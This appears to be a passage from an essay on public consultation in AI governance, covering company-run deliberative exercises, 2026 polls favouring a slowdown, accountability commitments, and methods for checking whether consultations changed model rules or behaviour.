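AI companies or their partners largely set the questions in the exercises the companies ran. Meta decides which topics suit a forum, OpenAI selected the requests that people judged, and Anthropic and its partner asked how a chatbot should behave. Participants could not answer any of these questions by saying that a company should build its next model more slowly, or not at all.

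Hendrix reports five American polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll used different wording, which probably accounts for part of the range. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another finding, that 63% of Americans favour a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place.

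These polls show that the question is worth considering, but they don't settle it. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls give only a broad idea of how the public might judge particular proposals. Someone who favours a pause may be thinking of three months or ten years, and may change their mind if other countries don't join. A company or government could commission a deliberative poll on the pace of AI that covers these conditions, with the methods Meta already uses.

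Austin argues that AI governance has to be representative, transparent and accountable. Companies have met parts of this standard, since Meta's forums used representative samples and OpenAI published its data. But participants have no way to hold a company to account if it ignores them. In the conversation with OpenAI, Tang suggested that organisers commit in advance to answering the ten statements with the most support across groups, or every statement above 85%. OpenAI's staff would still decide, but they would have to explain a refusal to people who knew about the commitment.

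### Evidence that the public changed something

A company can truthfully report that its rules match public opinion even if it had planned those rules before asking the public. To show that the consultation made a difference, the company could write down beforehand which rules it would adopt without it, and publish this with the results. The most convincing cases would be those where the company then changed its plans and lost money or users as a result.

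The 2023 experiment is a good starting point for testing whether a rule chosen by the public changes how a model behaves. Researchers could train several pairs of models that differ only in whether they were trained on the rule, then test them in situations where it should matter. They could also show each pair's answers, without labels, to the original participants and to a new sample. If people can't tell which model follows the rule, then adding it to the written rules didn't noticeably change the model's behavior.

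To check whether a consultation changed a policy, outsiders need the dated drafts from before and after it and the reasons for rejecting each proposal. They also need to check again when the text changes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 and removed much of its detailed guidance on style. Such a rewrite can remove a rule that the public won in an earlier version without anyone openly deciding to overrule them.
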